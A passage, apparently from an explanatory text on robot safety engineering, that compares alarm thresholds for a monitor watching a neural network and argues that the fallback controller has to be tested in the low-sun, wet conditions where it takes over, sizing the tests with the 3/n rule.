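|---|---|---|---|
| Misses 40%, stops 0.5% of good trips | 2.9% | 0.157% | 0.131% |
| Misses 20%, stops 3% of good trips | 6.1% | 0.147% | 0.093% |
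| Misses 5%, stops 15% of good trips | 18.2% | 0.233% | 0.069% |

The most sensitive monitor is the safest with the good fallback but removes almost none of the original risk with the poor one. Engineers therefore have to test the fallback before they can choose the alarm level.

Engineers also have to test the fallback in the conditions where it will take over. Suppose it fails in 1.8% of trips in low sun on wet ground, where its cameras may have the same trouble as the network's, and in 0.1% of other trips. Tests on ordinary days would show 0.1%, and the engineers would expect a total failure rate of 0.093%. But slightly more than half of the fallback's real trips would be in low sun, so the actual total would be 0.147%. The tests should start from the moments when the monitor raises an alarm, with the robot moving and the sun in its cameras. By the $3/n$ rule, about 600 such runs without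 a failure would support the 0.5% failure rate that the fallback needs to match retraining.
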